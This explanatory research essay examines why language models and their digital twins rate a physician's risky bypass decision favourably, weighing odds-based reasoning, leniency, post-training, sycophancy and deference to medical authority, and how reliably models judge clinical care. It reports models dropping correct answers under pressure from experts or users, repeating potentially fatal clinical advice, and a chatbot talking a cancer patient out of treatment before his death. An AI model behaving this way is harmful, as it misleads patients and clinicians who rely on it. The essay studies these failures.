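A judge who followed the odds would approve of both decisions, as GPT-4.1-mini did. The expected gain is two and a half times as large in the second version, but GPT-4.1-mini's ratings hardly changed and those of gpt-oss-120b rose by only 0.04 points. These small changes don't rule out that the two models followed the odds, because the scale measures whether the decision was correct, not how much better it was than the alternative. A judge who had worked out that operating was better might answer "correct, all things considered" both times. The DeepSeek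 and Qwen models are harder to explain this way, since they rated the better bet lower. The odds may have contributed to their approval, but the patient's death outweighed any effect of the better odds.

If the death rate rose to 40%, the man's expected years of life with the operation would fall to 9, fewer than he has without it. A model that bases its ratings on the odds should then rate the decision to operate much lower, although pain relief might still be a reason for it.

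### Why people find the decision difficult

Someone who dislikes gambling with a life could reasonably refuse the operation, even though the arithmetic favours it. A death would cost the man ten years he could otherwise expect, while a success would add five years at the end of his life. On the 100-point scale from Baron and Hershey's second experiment, counting years alone puts the ten years without surgery at 67 (10 ÷ 15). The operation stops being worthwhile only at 92, so a person who refuses must value those ten years at well above 67.

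People do not always hesitate, though. Baron and Hershey reused the heart case in two later experiments, with a scale from −30 to 30. Dividing those ratings by ten makes them roughly comparable with the original ratings.

| 1988 experiment | Participants | After success | After death | Favourability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 20 | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.40 |
| Experiment 2 | 41 | 1.99 | 1.57 | 1.78 |
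| Experiment 4 | 29 | 1.86 | 1.56 | 1.71 |

The later participants were about as favourable as gpt-oss-120b, the most generous model in the table from Zhang and Ma, at 1.81. The new scale may partly explain this, and the samples were small. Differences between the tasks could also matter. In Experiment 2, participants had to rate how much the possible death and the possible success should count, which may have drawn their attention to the odds. In Experiment 4, participants read that the physician had consulted the patient, who could not decide and asked for advice. This removed one reason to object to the physician's choice.

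These results make the models' approval look less surprising. People's own ratings of the physician change by more than a point depending on how researchers present the case, while the models in the later comparison rated the physician about half a point higher, at most, than the survey respondents did.

### Hyper-rational twins

Calculation would be a more convincing explanation if the twins were generally better than people at this kind of reasoning. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found some evidence that they are. 1,784 respondents from the original survey took part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes on subjects ranging from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions in the role of each person's twin, using that person's answers to the whole original survey.

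One of the five distortions is called "hyper-rationality". On questions with a correct answer, the twins tended to show perfect knowledge where people did not. They chose answers that reflect good numerical intuition more often than people did. They also failed to reproduce two well-known effects in which adding a third option changes people's preference between the first two.

The original survey contains a similar example. When people repeatedly bet on an uncertain event, their best strategy is to choose the more likely result every time, but many spread their bets in proportion to the odds. About 30% of the respondents chose the best strategy. All the GPT-4.1-mini twins chose it, as did the twins on every model that Zhang and Ma tested.

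Yet the same GPT-4.1-mini twins made other mistakes about odds. They reproduced denominator neglect, in which people prefer a large tray with more winning marbles to a small tray with a better chance of winning. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of the 16 human effects in the survey and still rated the physician more favourably than people did when the operation succeeded. Good reasoning on some questions therefore doesn't show that a model worked out the odds of the bypass operation.

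Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) give another reason for doubt in *Mimicry Without Understanding*. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that were worth the same, although people preferred one of them. The models then chose between a lottery that paid 10 units in one currency or the other and a fixed sum in a single currency. They picked the fixed sum more often when it was in the currency people preferred. This preference weakened as the fixed sum fell from 10 to 8 and then to 5, so the models' choices depended on both expected value and a human preference that had no bearing on what the money was worth.

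In other experiments, descriptions of people's loss aversion made the models more loss averse, even when the text called it a bias. Loss aversion is the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. If models can copy a bias from text that identifies it as one, text about outcome bias may not prevent them from showing it. The odds probably contributed to the models' approval of the physician, but these experiments make it unlikely that the ratings depended on expected value alone.

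### How much a twin depends on the person

The results from Peng and colleagues also help show whose opinion a twin's rating represents. Peng and colleagues compared the full twins with versions of GPT-4.1 given less information, and with random answers. Accuracy has the same meaning as in the original survey, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
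|---|---|---|
| All survey answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Background details only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model more than 500 answers from each person improved its accuracy by only 0.014 over giving it no personal information. The answers helped more with distinguishing one person from another, but the correlation remained low. The full twins' answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information (0.175 away on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the people they were supposed to imitate (0.252 away).

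A twin's high rating of the physician is therefore probably close to the rating the model would give when simulating anyone. This is an inference from other topics, because the bypass question was not among the 164 outcomes. Still, it suggests that the explanation lies mainly in the model rather than in the profiles.

Across the 164 outcomes, the digital twins' average answer differed from people's by 0.35 standard deviations. On the bypass question, the four models that rated the physician more favourably than the respondents did so by about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, using the estimate of 1.3 points for the spread of human ratings. Gaps of this size are ordinary for digital twins, whatever the subject, so the physician's rating may not need a specifically medical explanation.

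### Trust in medicine

Toubia and colleagues suspected a medical explanation because of a second question, about a vaccine. The vaccine prevents a flu that kills 10% of the people it affects, but has a 5% chance of killing a recipient. Anyone who would otherwise catch the flu halves their risk of death by taking the vaccine. Many people still refuse it. Psychologists call this omission bias, a preference for harm from doing nothing over a smaller harm from acting.

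| Respondents | Refused the vaccine |
|---|---|
| People, first answer | 45.1% |
| People, repeated answer | 44.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 9.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 0.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.3% |

This difference is much larger than the one in ratings of the physician, and it appears in every model in the table. A high opinion of medicine could explain it, but comparing the odds could explain it equally well, because the vaccine, like the operation, has better odds than the alternative. Swapping the two death rates would distinguish these explanations. If the vaccine killed 10% and the flu 5%, a model that followed the odds would refuse the vaccine, while one that favoured medical treatment in general might still accept it.

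The models that accepted the vaccine most readily did not consistently rate the physician highest, although they should have if trust in medicine explained both results. Qwen almost never refused the vaccine and had a favourability of 1.64, while gpt-oss-120b refused more often but had a favourability of 1.81. Only four models have both figures, which is too few to rule out a connection.

Politics may also have affected the vaccine answers. Toubia and colleagues point out that vaccination is politically polarised in the United States, and that GPT models may represent conservative views poorly. In another part of the survey, about 45% of people supported more deportations, while 74.1% of the twins opposed them. A political slant could explain some of the missing refusals, but it is a less natural explanation for the bypass ratings, since whether to operate on a heart patient is not obviously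 a political question.

If models trust doctors in particular, they should rate the operation higher when a physician chooses it than when the patient does. People show no such preference. In the 1988 heart case, favourability was 0.40 for the physician and 0.88 for the patient in Experiment 1, and 1.78 and 1.70 in Experiment 2. In the online replication by Aiyer and colleagues, it was 1.13 for the physician and 1.33 for the patient. The survey did not include a version in which the patient chooses, so the models could not be tested for this preference.

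Some evidence suggests that models have a high opinion of people in general. In one of the 19 later studies, the twins were more likely than their human counterparts to believe that people are fair and can be trusted. They were also more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone, which suggests that they support public healthcare but not necessarily that they trust a particular doctor's judgment. But GPT-4 judged the treatment that ended badly harshly in Wang and Redelmeier's experiment, so at least one model did not give clinicians the benefit of the doubt.

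The difference could also arise because some people distrust doctors and so rate the physician lower than a model without that distrust would. However, the respondents' favourability of 1.27 was slightly higher than the replication participants', so they do not seem to have been unusually harsh. The better odds in the failure version may have helped to raise the respondents' ratings.

Someone can give a low rating while having complete confidence in the surgeon's skill, because they object on ethical grounds to a physician making the choice, as some participants in the replication did. A model may take "His physician decided to go ahead" to mean that the patient had agreed. Adding a sentence about consent to the case would show how much of the gap depends on this difference in reading.

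General surveys of Americans' trust in physicians can't show whether trust explains the gap between people's ratings and the models', since a person might distrust physicians in general and still think this operation was worth the risk. Researchers would need to ask the same people how much they trust physicians and how they rate this decision, then see whether those with more trust rate the physician as highly as the models do.

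### Reluctance to blame

Perhaps models are lenient towards everyone. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, gave 12 models cases in which two patients need the same donated kidney. The patients are alike, except that one used to smoke, drink heavily or abuse drugs, which can contribute to kidney failure. Both now have the same prospects of recovery. The models answered as participants in a study, and the researchers compared their answers with people's answers from earlier research.

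| Statement, rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| It would be unfair to decide on the basis of the patient's behaviour | 5.61 | 3.90 |
| The patient was responsible for the behaviour | 5.38 | 5.95 |
| The patient was responsible for the kidney failure | 3.89 | 5.17 |
| It is the patient's own fault if the kidney goes to the other person | 2.90 | 4.84 |

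The models were more lenient than people on every question, and the difference was largest for fault. When asked which patient should get the kidney, 67.6% of people chose the one with no history of harmful behaviour, while the models favoured choosing at random in 82.6% of their answers. The person the models declined to blame was a patient, so their leniency towards the physician need not reflect special respect for professionals.

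The models did not excuse everything, however. In a related set of cases, they rated patients' responsibility for their own behaviour at 4.43 on a five-point scale, almost the same as people did (4.42). They rated smokers as responsible for choosing to smoke, but tended not to rate them as deserving to lose a kidney because of it.

The models were also more sensitive than people to what the patient could have known. Their average rating of fault was 3.82 when the patient knew that the behaviour could damage the kidneys, and 1.45 when the patient neither knew nor had easy access to the information. People's average ratings differed by at most 0.61 between the versions. Decision theorists recommend judging the physician, too, by what they knew at the time. Judging this way could help explain why some models approved of the physician's decision even after the patient died, since the physician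 knew the odds and they were good. But the models still assigned less fault than people did on average even when the patient knew the risk, so the patient's ignorance explains only part of their leniency.

If the models are reluctant to blame, this should raise their bypass ratings most after a death, when people are most likely to find fault, and much less after a success. The next table shows how far each model's ratings were above or below the respondents' ratings.

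| Model | Difference after success | Difference after death |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | +0.27 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +0.35 | +0.09 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | +0.37 | −0.37 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | +0.34 | +0.40 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +0.13 | +0.95 |

Only gpt-oss-120b clearly fits this explanation. Nearly all of its extra approval came when the patient died, although the better odds in that version could also explain it. Two of the DeepSeek models gave their extra approval mainly after the success, when there was little to blame anyone for. DeepSeek V4-Flash judged the physician more harshly than people did when the patient died.

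DeepSeek V4-Flash was also in the kidney study. With reasoning on or off, it gave the kidney to the patient with no harmful history in at most 5% of its answers. The same model therefore rarely held a patient's behaviour against them, but it rated a physician lower after an unlucky death. Although refusing someone a kidney has far worse consequences than giving a low rating, a tendency to be lenient with everyone can't explain both results.

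### Post-training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of post-training, people compare possible answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. If they prefer tactful and uncontroversial answers, the model may learn to avoid harsh judgments, or to speak well of respected institutions such as hospitals. It is a separate question whether the model would then be agreeing with users or deferring to experts.

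If this explanation is right, a model should rate the physician lower before post-training than after. It should also favourably rate people outside medicine who took a similar risk, such as an engineer or an official.

Peng and colleagues found several differences that fit this pattern. Their twins tended to give more socially desirable answers than people did. They were also more accepting of hiring algorithms, found targeted advertising less intrusive, and viewed people who donate to both political parties more favourably. But not all their answers favoured institutions. The twins more strongly supported government regulation of fees and surcharges, which businesses that charge them would probably oppose. Peng and colleagues mention human feedback, the original training text and the provider's general instructions to the model as possible sources of these opinions, but they did not test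 which was responsible.

Hosseini and colleagues consider the same explanation for the kidney decisions. They accept that human feedback may encourage models to treat the two patients equally, because it penalises answers that seem discriminatory. But they argue it can't be the whole cause. The models went beyond avoiding the choice and called it unfair to use the patient's behaviour. When they reasoned before answering, most models assigned more responsibility but were no more willing to act on it. Hosseini and colleagues also examined 279 answers in which models with reasoning switched on had rated the patient as highly responsible and still chosen at random. In 97% of these, the text acknowledged the patient's responsibility and then appealed to fairness.

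This is good evidence that the answers follow a consistent principle, but that principle could still have come from post-training. Developers can reward an argument about fairness just as they can reward a cautious answer, and post-training partly shapes the reasoning a model writes. Only a comparison of model versions could show whether post-training was the source, and Hosseini and colleagues did not make one.

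The bypass ratings provide some evidence against the simple explanation that post-training always makes a model generous. All the models that Zhang and Ma tested were assistants that had gone through post-training, yet their favourability ranged from 1.27 to 1.81 among the five with published averages. DeepSeek V4-Flash was no more favourable than people. The effect might depend on each company's post-training methods.

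Ordinary training text alone could also produce the approval. Medical writing presents bypass surgery as an established treatment, and a model that had learned from it might call the decision correct before any post-training. Researchers could check this with Baron and Hershey's parallel case about a liver ailment. In all three experiments that used both cases, people rated the physician's choice slightly lower in the liver case than in the heart case. If a model's rating dropped much more than people's did, that would suggest it was relying on what it had learned about heart surgery.

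Neither Toubia and colleagues nor Zhang and Ma gave the bypass question to the same model before and after post-training, so we can't tell from their results whether post-training raised the ratings. Researchers could make this comparison because some developers release both versions of a model. A model without post-training may continue the story instead of answering the question, but researchers could still measure the probability it assigns to each of the seven answers. If it already favours "correct, all things considered", the approval probably comes from the training text. If the probability moves towards the top of the scale only after post-training, the developer's later choices are the more likely cause.

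## Is this sycophancy or deference to authority?

Sycophancy means siding with the user, but in the bypass case the user is a researcher who asks for a rating and offers no opinion. The physician is a character in the story, so approving of the operation doesn't flatter anyone in the conversation. Training that rewards agreeable answers might still make a model rate everyone more favourably, but that is a much broader tendency than sycophancy.

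Deference to authority is a better candidate, since the person being rated is a doctor. But a high rating isn't enough to show it. A model defers only if it would give the same decision a lower rating when someone of lower status made it. Researchers could measure both tendencies by changing one detail of the case at a time:

sycophancy effect = mean rating when the user praises the decision − mean rating when the user criticises it

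deference effect = mean rating when a senior physician decides − mean rating when someone of lower status makes the same decision

The three models in this table are invented, and all of them give the original case a 2.

| Invented model | Original case | A trainee decides | User praises the decision | User criticises the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous to everyone | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Deferential | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
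| Sycophantic | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Toubia and colleagues, like Zhang and Ma, used only the original case, so their results can't distinguish between these models. A trainee is a better comparison than the patient, because letting the patient choose also removes the objection that the physician decided for him.

Even a clear deference effect would not always be a mistake. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls a judgement biased when it changes with something irrelevant to quality. If nobody knows an operation's odds of success, an experienced surgeon's decision to operate is some evidence that the odds are good. The bypass case states the odds, so the physician's rank should matter very little.

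### Users and other sources

Models often defer to sources other than the user. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took multiple-choice questions that four models from OpenAI and Anthropic had answered correctly, and added a claim that a wrong answer was right. The models changed their answers more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. When the user and such a source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly followed the source.

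The researchers also told the models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer. The user's mistake still misled the models about as often. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy about facts is largely a failure to weigh evidence, in which a bare assertion counts for too much. They would also judge a model's change of mind by the evidence it had, not by whether the new answer proved correct, which is the standard Baron and Hershey apply to physicians.

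On this account, the sentence "His physician decided to go ahead" may raise the rating because it shows that someone thought the operation worthwhile. This would not require flattery or special respect for doctors. However, a neutral third party influenced the models less than the user did, so the size of the effect would probably depend on who made the decision.

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) distinguishes more sharply between users and sources. Kumar and Chopra attributed the same wrong answer either to "the verified source" or to a user who claimed to be an expert. Attributing it to the source overturned 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models, and in most models the source had more influence than the user. In some of the models, they then identified and removed the pattern of activity associated with each kind of claim. In Qwen3.5, removing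 the source pattern cut agreement with a wrong source by about 70 percentage points and agreement with a wrong user by only 17. Removing the user pattern cut agreement with the source by 11 points and with the user by 42.

Shapira and colleagues, by contrast, found that disabling the parts of a model that support sycophancy also weakened its response to reliable sources. The two results are compatible if sycophancy and deference to authority share some mechanisms, and in Qwen3.5 removing either one reduced both kinds of agreement. On the bypass question, a model trained to resist its users could therefore still be too ready to accept a doctor's view.

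### The effect of medical rank

*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing deference. The researchers gave three models 308 multiple-choice questions based on patient cases, along with the answer a clinician had selected. The clinician was a third party, as in the bypass case, and only the job title changed. For each job title, the table shows how often a model switched to the clinician's answer when it would otherwise have chosen a different one.

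| Model | Medical student | Resident (doctor in training) | Attending (fully qualified) | Specialist in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 5.4% | 7.4% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o | 2.0% | 3.2% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 3.1% | 4.4% | 6.3% | 5.8% |

A specialist was about four times as persuasive as a medical student to Claude Sonnet 5, and six times as persuasive to GPT-4o. Some of this difference may be sensible, because specialists are right more often. But it is hard to defend the 3.2 percentage point fall in GPT-4o's accuracy when a student gave it the *correct* answer. GPT-4o also followed doctors from a prestigious academic hospital more often than those from a rural one (6.6% versus 2.8%), while the hospital made little difference to Claude Sonnet 5.

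Rank still mattered less than argument. When GPT-4o had started with a wrong answer, it switched to the correct one in 58.0% of cases if a student explained it, and in 36.4% if a specialist gave it without explanation. The bypass case gives the physician's decision but no argument for it. It also describes him as the patient's physician, which is closer to "attending" than to "specialist", and attending doctors changed few answers. These results suggest that any effect of deference on ratings of the bypass decision is modest. The comparison is loose, though, because switching to another diagnosis is a bigger step than adding half a point to a rating.

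Smaller models can react far more strongly. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three small open models a wrong hint on medical exam questions and attributed it to people of four ranks. When the hint was attributed to a board-certified physician, accuracy fell from roughly 60% to between 15% and 34%. The same hint attributed to a first-year student had almost no effect. In one example, Gemma-2-9B worked out the correct laboratory values for a diabetic patient, then chose the physician's answer, which contradicted them. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that misleading endorsements from credible people also lowered the accuracy of reasoning models.

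In other experiments, the person with status is the user, which combines deference with sycophancy. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.2 million trials in which a user put a false medical claim to one of five open models. When the user challenged a correct answer, the model gave in to self-described physicians 9.0% of the time and to laypeople 5.1% of the time. The models gave in to medical students (8.2%) more often than to nurses (5.8%), so they were not simply following a ranking of clinical experience.

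*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) provides evidence against an effect of expertise. Models agreed with users' wrong opinions 63.7% of the time on average, and calling the user a beginner or an advanced learner changed the rate by at most 4.4%. However, these labels are much vaguer than a medical title. Joswin and colleagues also note that this study put the claim of expertise before the question, while theirs put it after.

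Uncertainty seems to matter as well. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) tested models on economics questions. Claimed expertise had no effect on GPT-5.4's basic tendency to give in, and only strengthened the link between the model's uncertainty and its willingness to change its answer. A model should therefore defer less when a case states the odds and the balance clearly favours surgery than when the diagnosis is puzzling, provided it uses the odds.

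### Seeing a clinician's opinion first

In the bypass case, the model learns the physician's decision before it gives its own view. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured how much this order can matter in a paper titled *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They tested eight models, some at several reasoning settings, for a total of 21 versions, on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each version first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. It then received the case again with a clinician's provisional diagnoses and plan, and an instruction to do its own analysis.

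Expert reasoning that included the right diagnosis made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely to list it. Reasoning that left it out made them 5.4 points less likely to list it on average, and made GPT-4o 29.8 points less likely. The models also copied dangerous advice. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated at least once 77.8% of the steps that doctors had classed as potentially fatal, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting.

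Lopez and colleagues call this "content steering", because the clinician's ideas reappear as if the model had reached them independently. The main experiment can't show whether the clinician's status was responsible, because nobody without medical training supplied the same ideas. In a follow-up that tests this more directly, the researchers told three models that the clinician was inexperienced, added a sentence in which the clinician admitted doubt, or did both. Across these variants, the share of moderately harmful steps that the models repeated in more than half of the runs fell from 24.2% to 1.2%. The clinician's presumed competence therefore seems to matter, although a warning that advice may be wrong should make a model more careful whoever gave the advice.

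The same method would work for the bypass case. A researcher could ask a model whether to operate, and only then reveal that the physician did. If the model recommends surgery about as readily as it approves of the physician's decision, that decision had little effect on the rating.

*LLMs Can Do Medical Harm*, from November 2025, tested whether models obey, which is different from whether they approve of a choice. It used six kinds of social pressure taken from the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who studied whether people would follow an experimenter's orders to hurt someone. In about 10.1 million runs of clinical cases with a safety or ethical dilemma, 20 models gave potentially harmful answers 11.7% of the time. Models gave the most harmful answers when an authority told them what to do or when someone else offered to take responsibility.

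The neutral versions produced the fewest harmful answers, but without a safety reminder they still produced them in roughly 14% to 16% of runs. The average across all conditions without the reminder was 16.6%, so much of the harm did not depend on pressure. A short reminder to check or escalate anything unsafe cut that average to 10.1%. The physician in the bypass case has already acted and gives the model no orders, so a model's readiness to follow unsafe orders does not determine whether it rates him fairly.

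### Siding with patients

Language models do not always defer to doctors, and can lead patients to reject medical advice. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which a chatbot convinced an elderly man with leukaemia that he had a rare complication, and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make it worse. He refused the treatment, even after two other doctors had contradicted the chatbot. By the time he changed his mind it was too late, and he died of the cancer.

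In their experiment, nine models diagnosed 1,391 written cases, and then a simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis without adding any medical information. The models adopted the patient's belief in 23.2% of conversations. The figure rose to 43.0% when patients said that their case was rare and that doctors had dismissed them for years, though it isn't clear which claim was more persuasive. A patient who expressed mild doubt without naming a disease changed the leading diagnosis more often than most patients who proposed one.

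The two consumer models did better. When the patient's belief was close to the right diagnosis, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. When the patient proposed an invented disease, the figures were 0% and 2.8%.

The model was the doctor these patients contradicted, so the experiment doesn't show how a model responds when a patient criticises someone else. But the models that gave high ratings in the bypass experiments had heard no complaints, and this experiment is a reason not to assume that they would still approve of the physician after talking with an unhappy patient.

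### Authority when models grade answers

Rating a physician's decision resembles another common task for models, comparing two answers and picking the better one. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) added invented citations to answers to test whether the grader would favour those answers. They tested seven language models and eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each allowed option instead of writing text.

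The typed models were less likely to favour an answer when it had a citation. Their typical accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the worse answer had the citation, and fell to 41% when the better one did. The 2026 language models were also less likely to favour the better answer when it had a citation, and citations affected them at least as much as they affected the 2024 models. Marking down cited answers may be good judgement, because some of the invented citations were implausible.

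In another test, Lukassen and colleagues attributed the worse answer to a strong recent model and the better one to an old, weak model. None of the five language models from 2026 showed a bias, which the researchers defined as at least 5 wrong reactions per 100 prompts beyond chance. The instructions had told the models not to favour particular names, so a model without that warning might behave differently. These results count against the idea that models generally rate work higher when it carries an impressive name, but none of the answers was attributed to a doctor.

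### A patient asks whether the surgeon erred

Suppose a man's father dies after an operation, and the son asks a chatbot whether the surgeon was wrong to operate. If the model rates surgeons' decisions too favourably, it may call this one reasonable even though the surgeon overlooked a worrying test result. The son might then never ask the hospital to investigate.

A model that gives too much weight to results would make a different mistake. It might tell a man that a sensible operation on his father was an error because his father died, and so lead him to file a complaint against a surgeon who had done nothing wrong. It would also reassure a woman who had survived a reckless operation, and she might let the same surgeon operate on her again.

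Sycophancy is a further problem because it makes the model's answer depend on who is asking. A sycophantic model tells the son who suspects a mistake that he is right, and tells his sister the same when she defends the surgeon. We can't predict either answer from the model's average rating of the physician, because the researchers who measured it expressed no view.

Patients use models to check what doctors tell them. *More than Decision Support* (2026) found that when a model agreed with a doctor's conclusion, patients felt more confident in it and followed it directly. When the model disagreed, patients weighed the two opinions and sometimes challenged the doctor. Patients would therefore lose a chance to catch an error if a model approved too readily, and could resist good advice if its criticism were unfounded.

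Correct information can also be easy to miss in a long reply. For *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians examined ten answers in which GPT-5 had corrected a patient's false assumption, and in three the correction took up no more than 5% of the text. The physicians also found that models did worse when a patient was very anxious or rejected an unwanted diagnosis. Someone who has just lost a parent may write in a similar state.

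The son can reduce these risks by describing the case only up to the decision, leaving out his suspicion and the death, and asking what a careful surgeon would have considered. He can then reveal the death and ask whether it provides any new evidence about the decision. But he probably doesn't know the test results or the odds that the surgeon discussed with his father, so a useful answer would list the records to request and the findings that would point to a mistake, instead of giving a verdict.

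### A hospital reviews its surgeons

A hospital that uses a model to review care faces the same errors on a larger scale. In an invented example, surgeons make 900 sound decisions to operate and 100 unsound ones. Patients die after 8% of the sound decisions (72 deaths) and 20% of the unsound ones (20 deaths), the same rates as for the careful and careless surgeons earlier.

| Invented reviewer | Unsound decisions found | Unsound decisions missed | Sound decisions criticised | Correct verdicts |
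|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves of everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90.0% |
| Criticises every decision followed by a death | 20 | 80 | 72 | 84.8% |
| Judges the decision, with some errors | 80 | 20 | 45 | 93.5% |

The reviewer who approves everything criticises no sound decisions but also catches no unsound ones. The reviewer who judges by results criticises 72 sound decisions and, because most patients survive even a bad decision, misses 80 unsound ones. Both can seem to do well if the hospital counts only correct verdicts. To tell them apart, it needs separate counts of the unsound decisions each one catches and the sound decisions each one criticises.

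*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports results for good and bad responses separately. Physicians and a model reviewed 1,285 exchanges between surgical patients and an AI assistant at the Mayo Clinic, and their classifications agreed in 93.1% of cases. On whether a response was correct, the model recognised 94.6% of the good responses and 90.2% of the bad ones. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and a reviewer who approved every response would score 0. But the model was checking a chatbot's replies, which is much easier than deciding whether a surgeon should have operated.

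Most research on models as reviewers in healthcare has the same limitation. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies in which a model graded another system's output. Where researchers compared the grades with experts' judgements, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied widely between tasks. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 13 of 49 studies used no human expert to check the model's grades.

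Models agree less with specialists on harder questions. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists and models ranked the answers that several AI tools gave to doctors' questions. The models generally agreed with the specialists on the best tool, but not on the order of the rest. The average correlation was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8, and combining several models brought it down to about zero. The models also rated the victories as more lopsided than the specialists did. In a study described in *AI Consilium* (2026), the ratings of more than 400 physicians also differed substantially from those of AI evaluators on real cases.

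Few studies have had models review people's work. In *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (Nolan and Burke, 2026), two models and a physician graded 12 medical students who interviewed actors playing patients. The rubric covered 55 points of history-taking and 19 of presentation, including diagnostic reasoning. But the actors' illnesses had no real outcomes, so this kind of test can't show whether a patient's death would change the grade.

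*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* checked whether a model that graded diagnoses favoured those from people or from an AI system. It found no sign of a preference in 37 patients with a diagnosis from each, but the sample was too small to rule one out. The comparison also doesn't show whether the grader would rate a consultant's diagnosis more favourably than a trainee's.

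A hospital can test for deference to authority by giving the model the same record twice and changing only the surgeon's rank. For routine reviews, it could withhold names and ranks as well as results, and ask the model for its own recommendation before showing it the surgeon's choice. Staff should not remove the surgeon's reasons, because these may include facts that make an unusual decision sensible.

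Making a model more resistant to opinion also makes it less responsive to good advice. In Lopez and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o gave up a wrong diagnosis every time a clinician argued for the right one, but it gave up a right diagnosis in 97% of cases when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with reasoning switched on gave up a right diagnosis in about 6% to 7% of cases, but corrected a wrong one in only about 27%. Shapira and colleagues found the same trade-off when they told models not to be sycophantic: the models also gave less weight to reliable sources.

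A reviewer like GPT-4o would excuse almost any surgeon who argued well, while one like GPT-5 might keep criticising a surgeon who had a good explanation. Before relying on either, the hospital could test it on past cases that its own experts have judged without knowing the outcomes. These should include unsound decisions that ended well, because a model that approves too readily and a model that judges decisions by their outcomes would both approve them.
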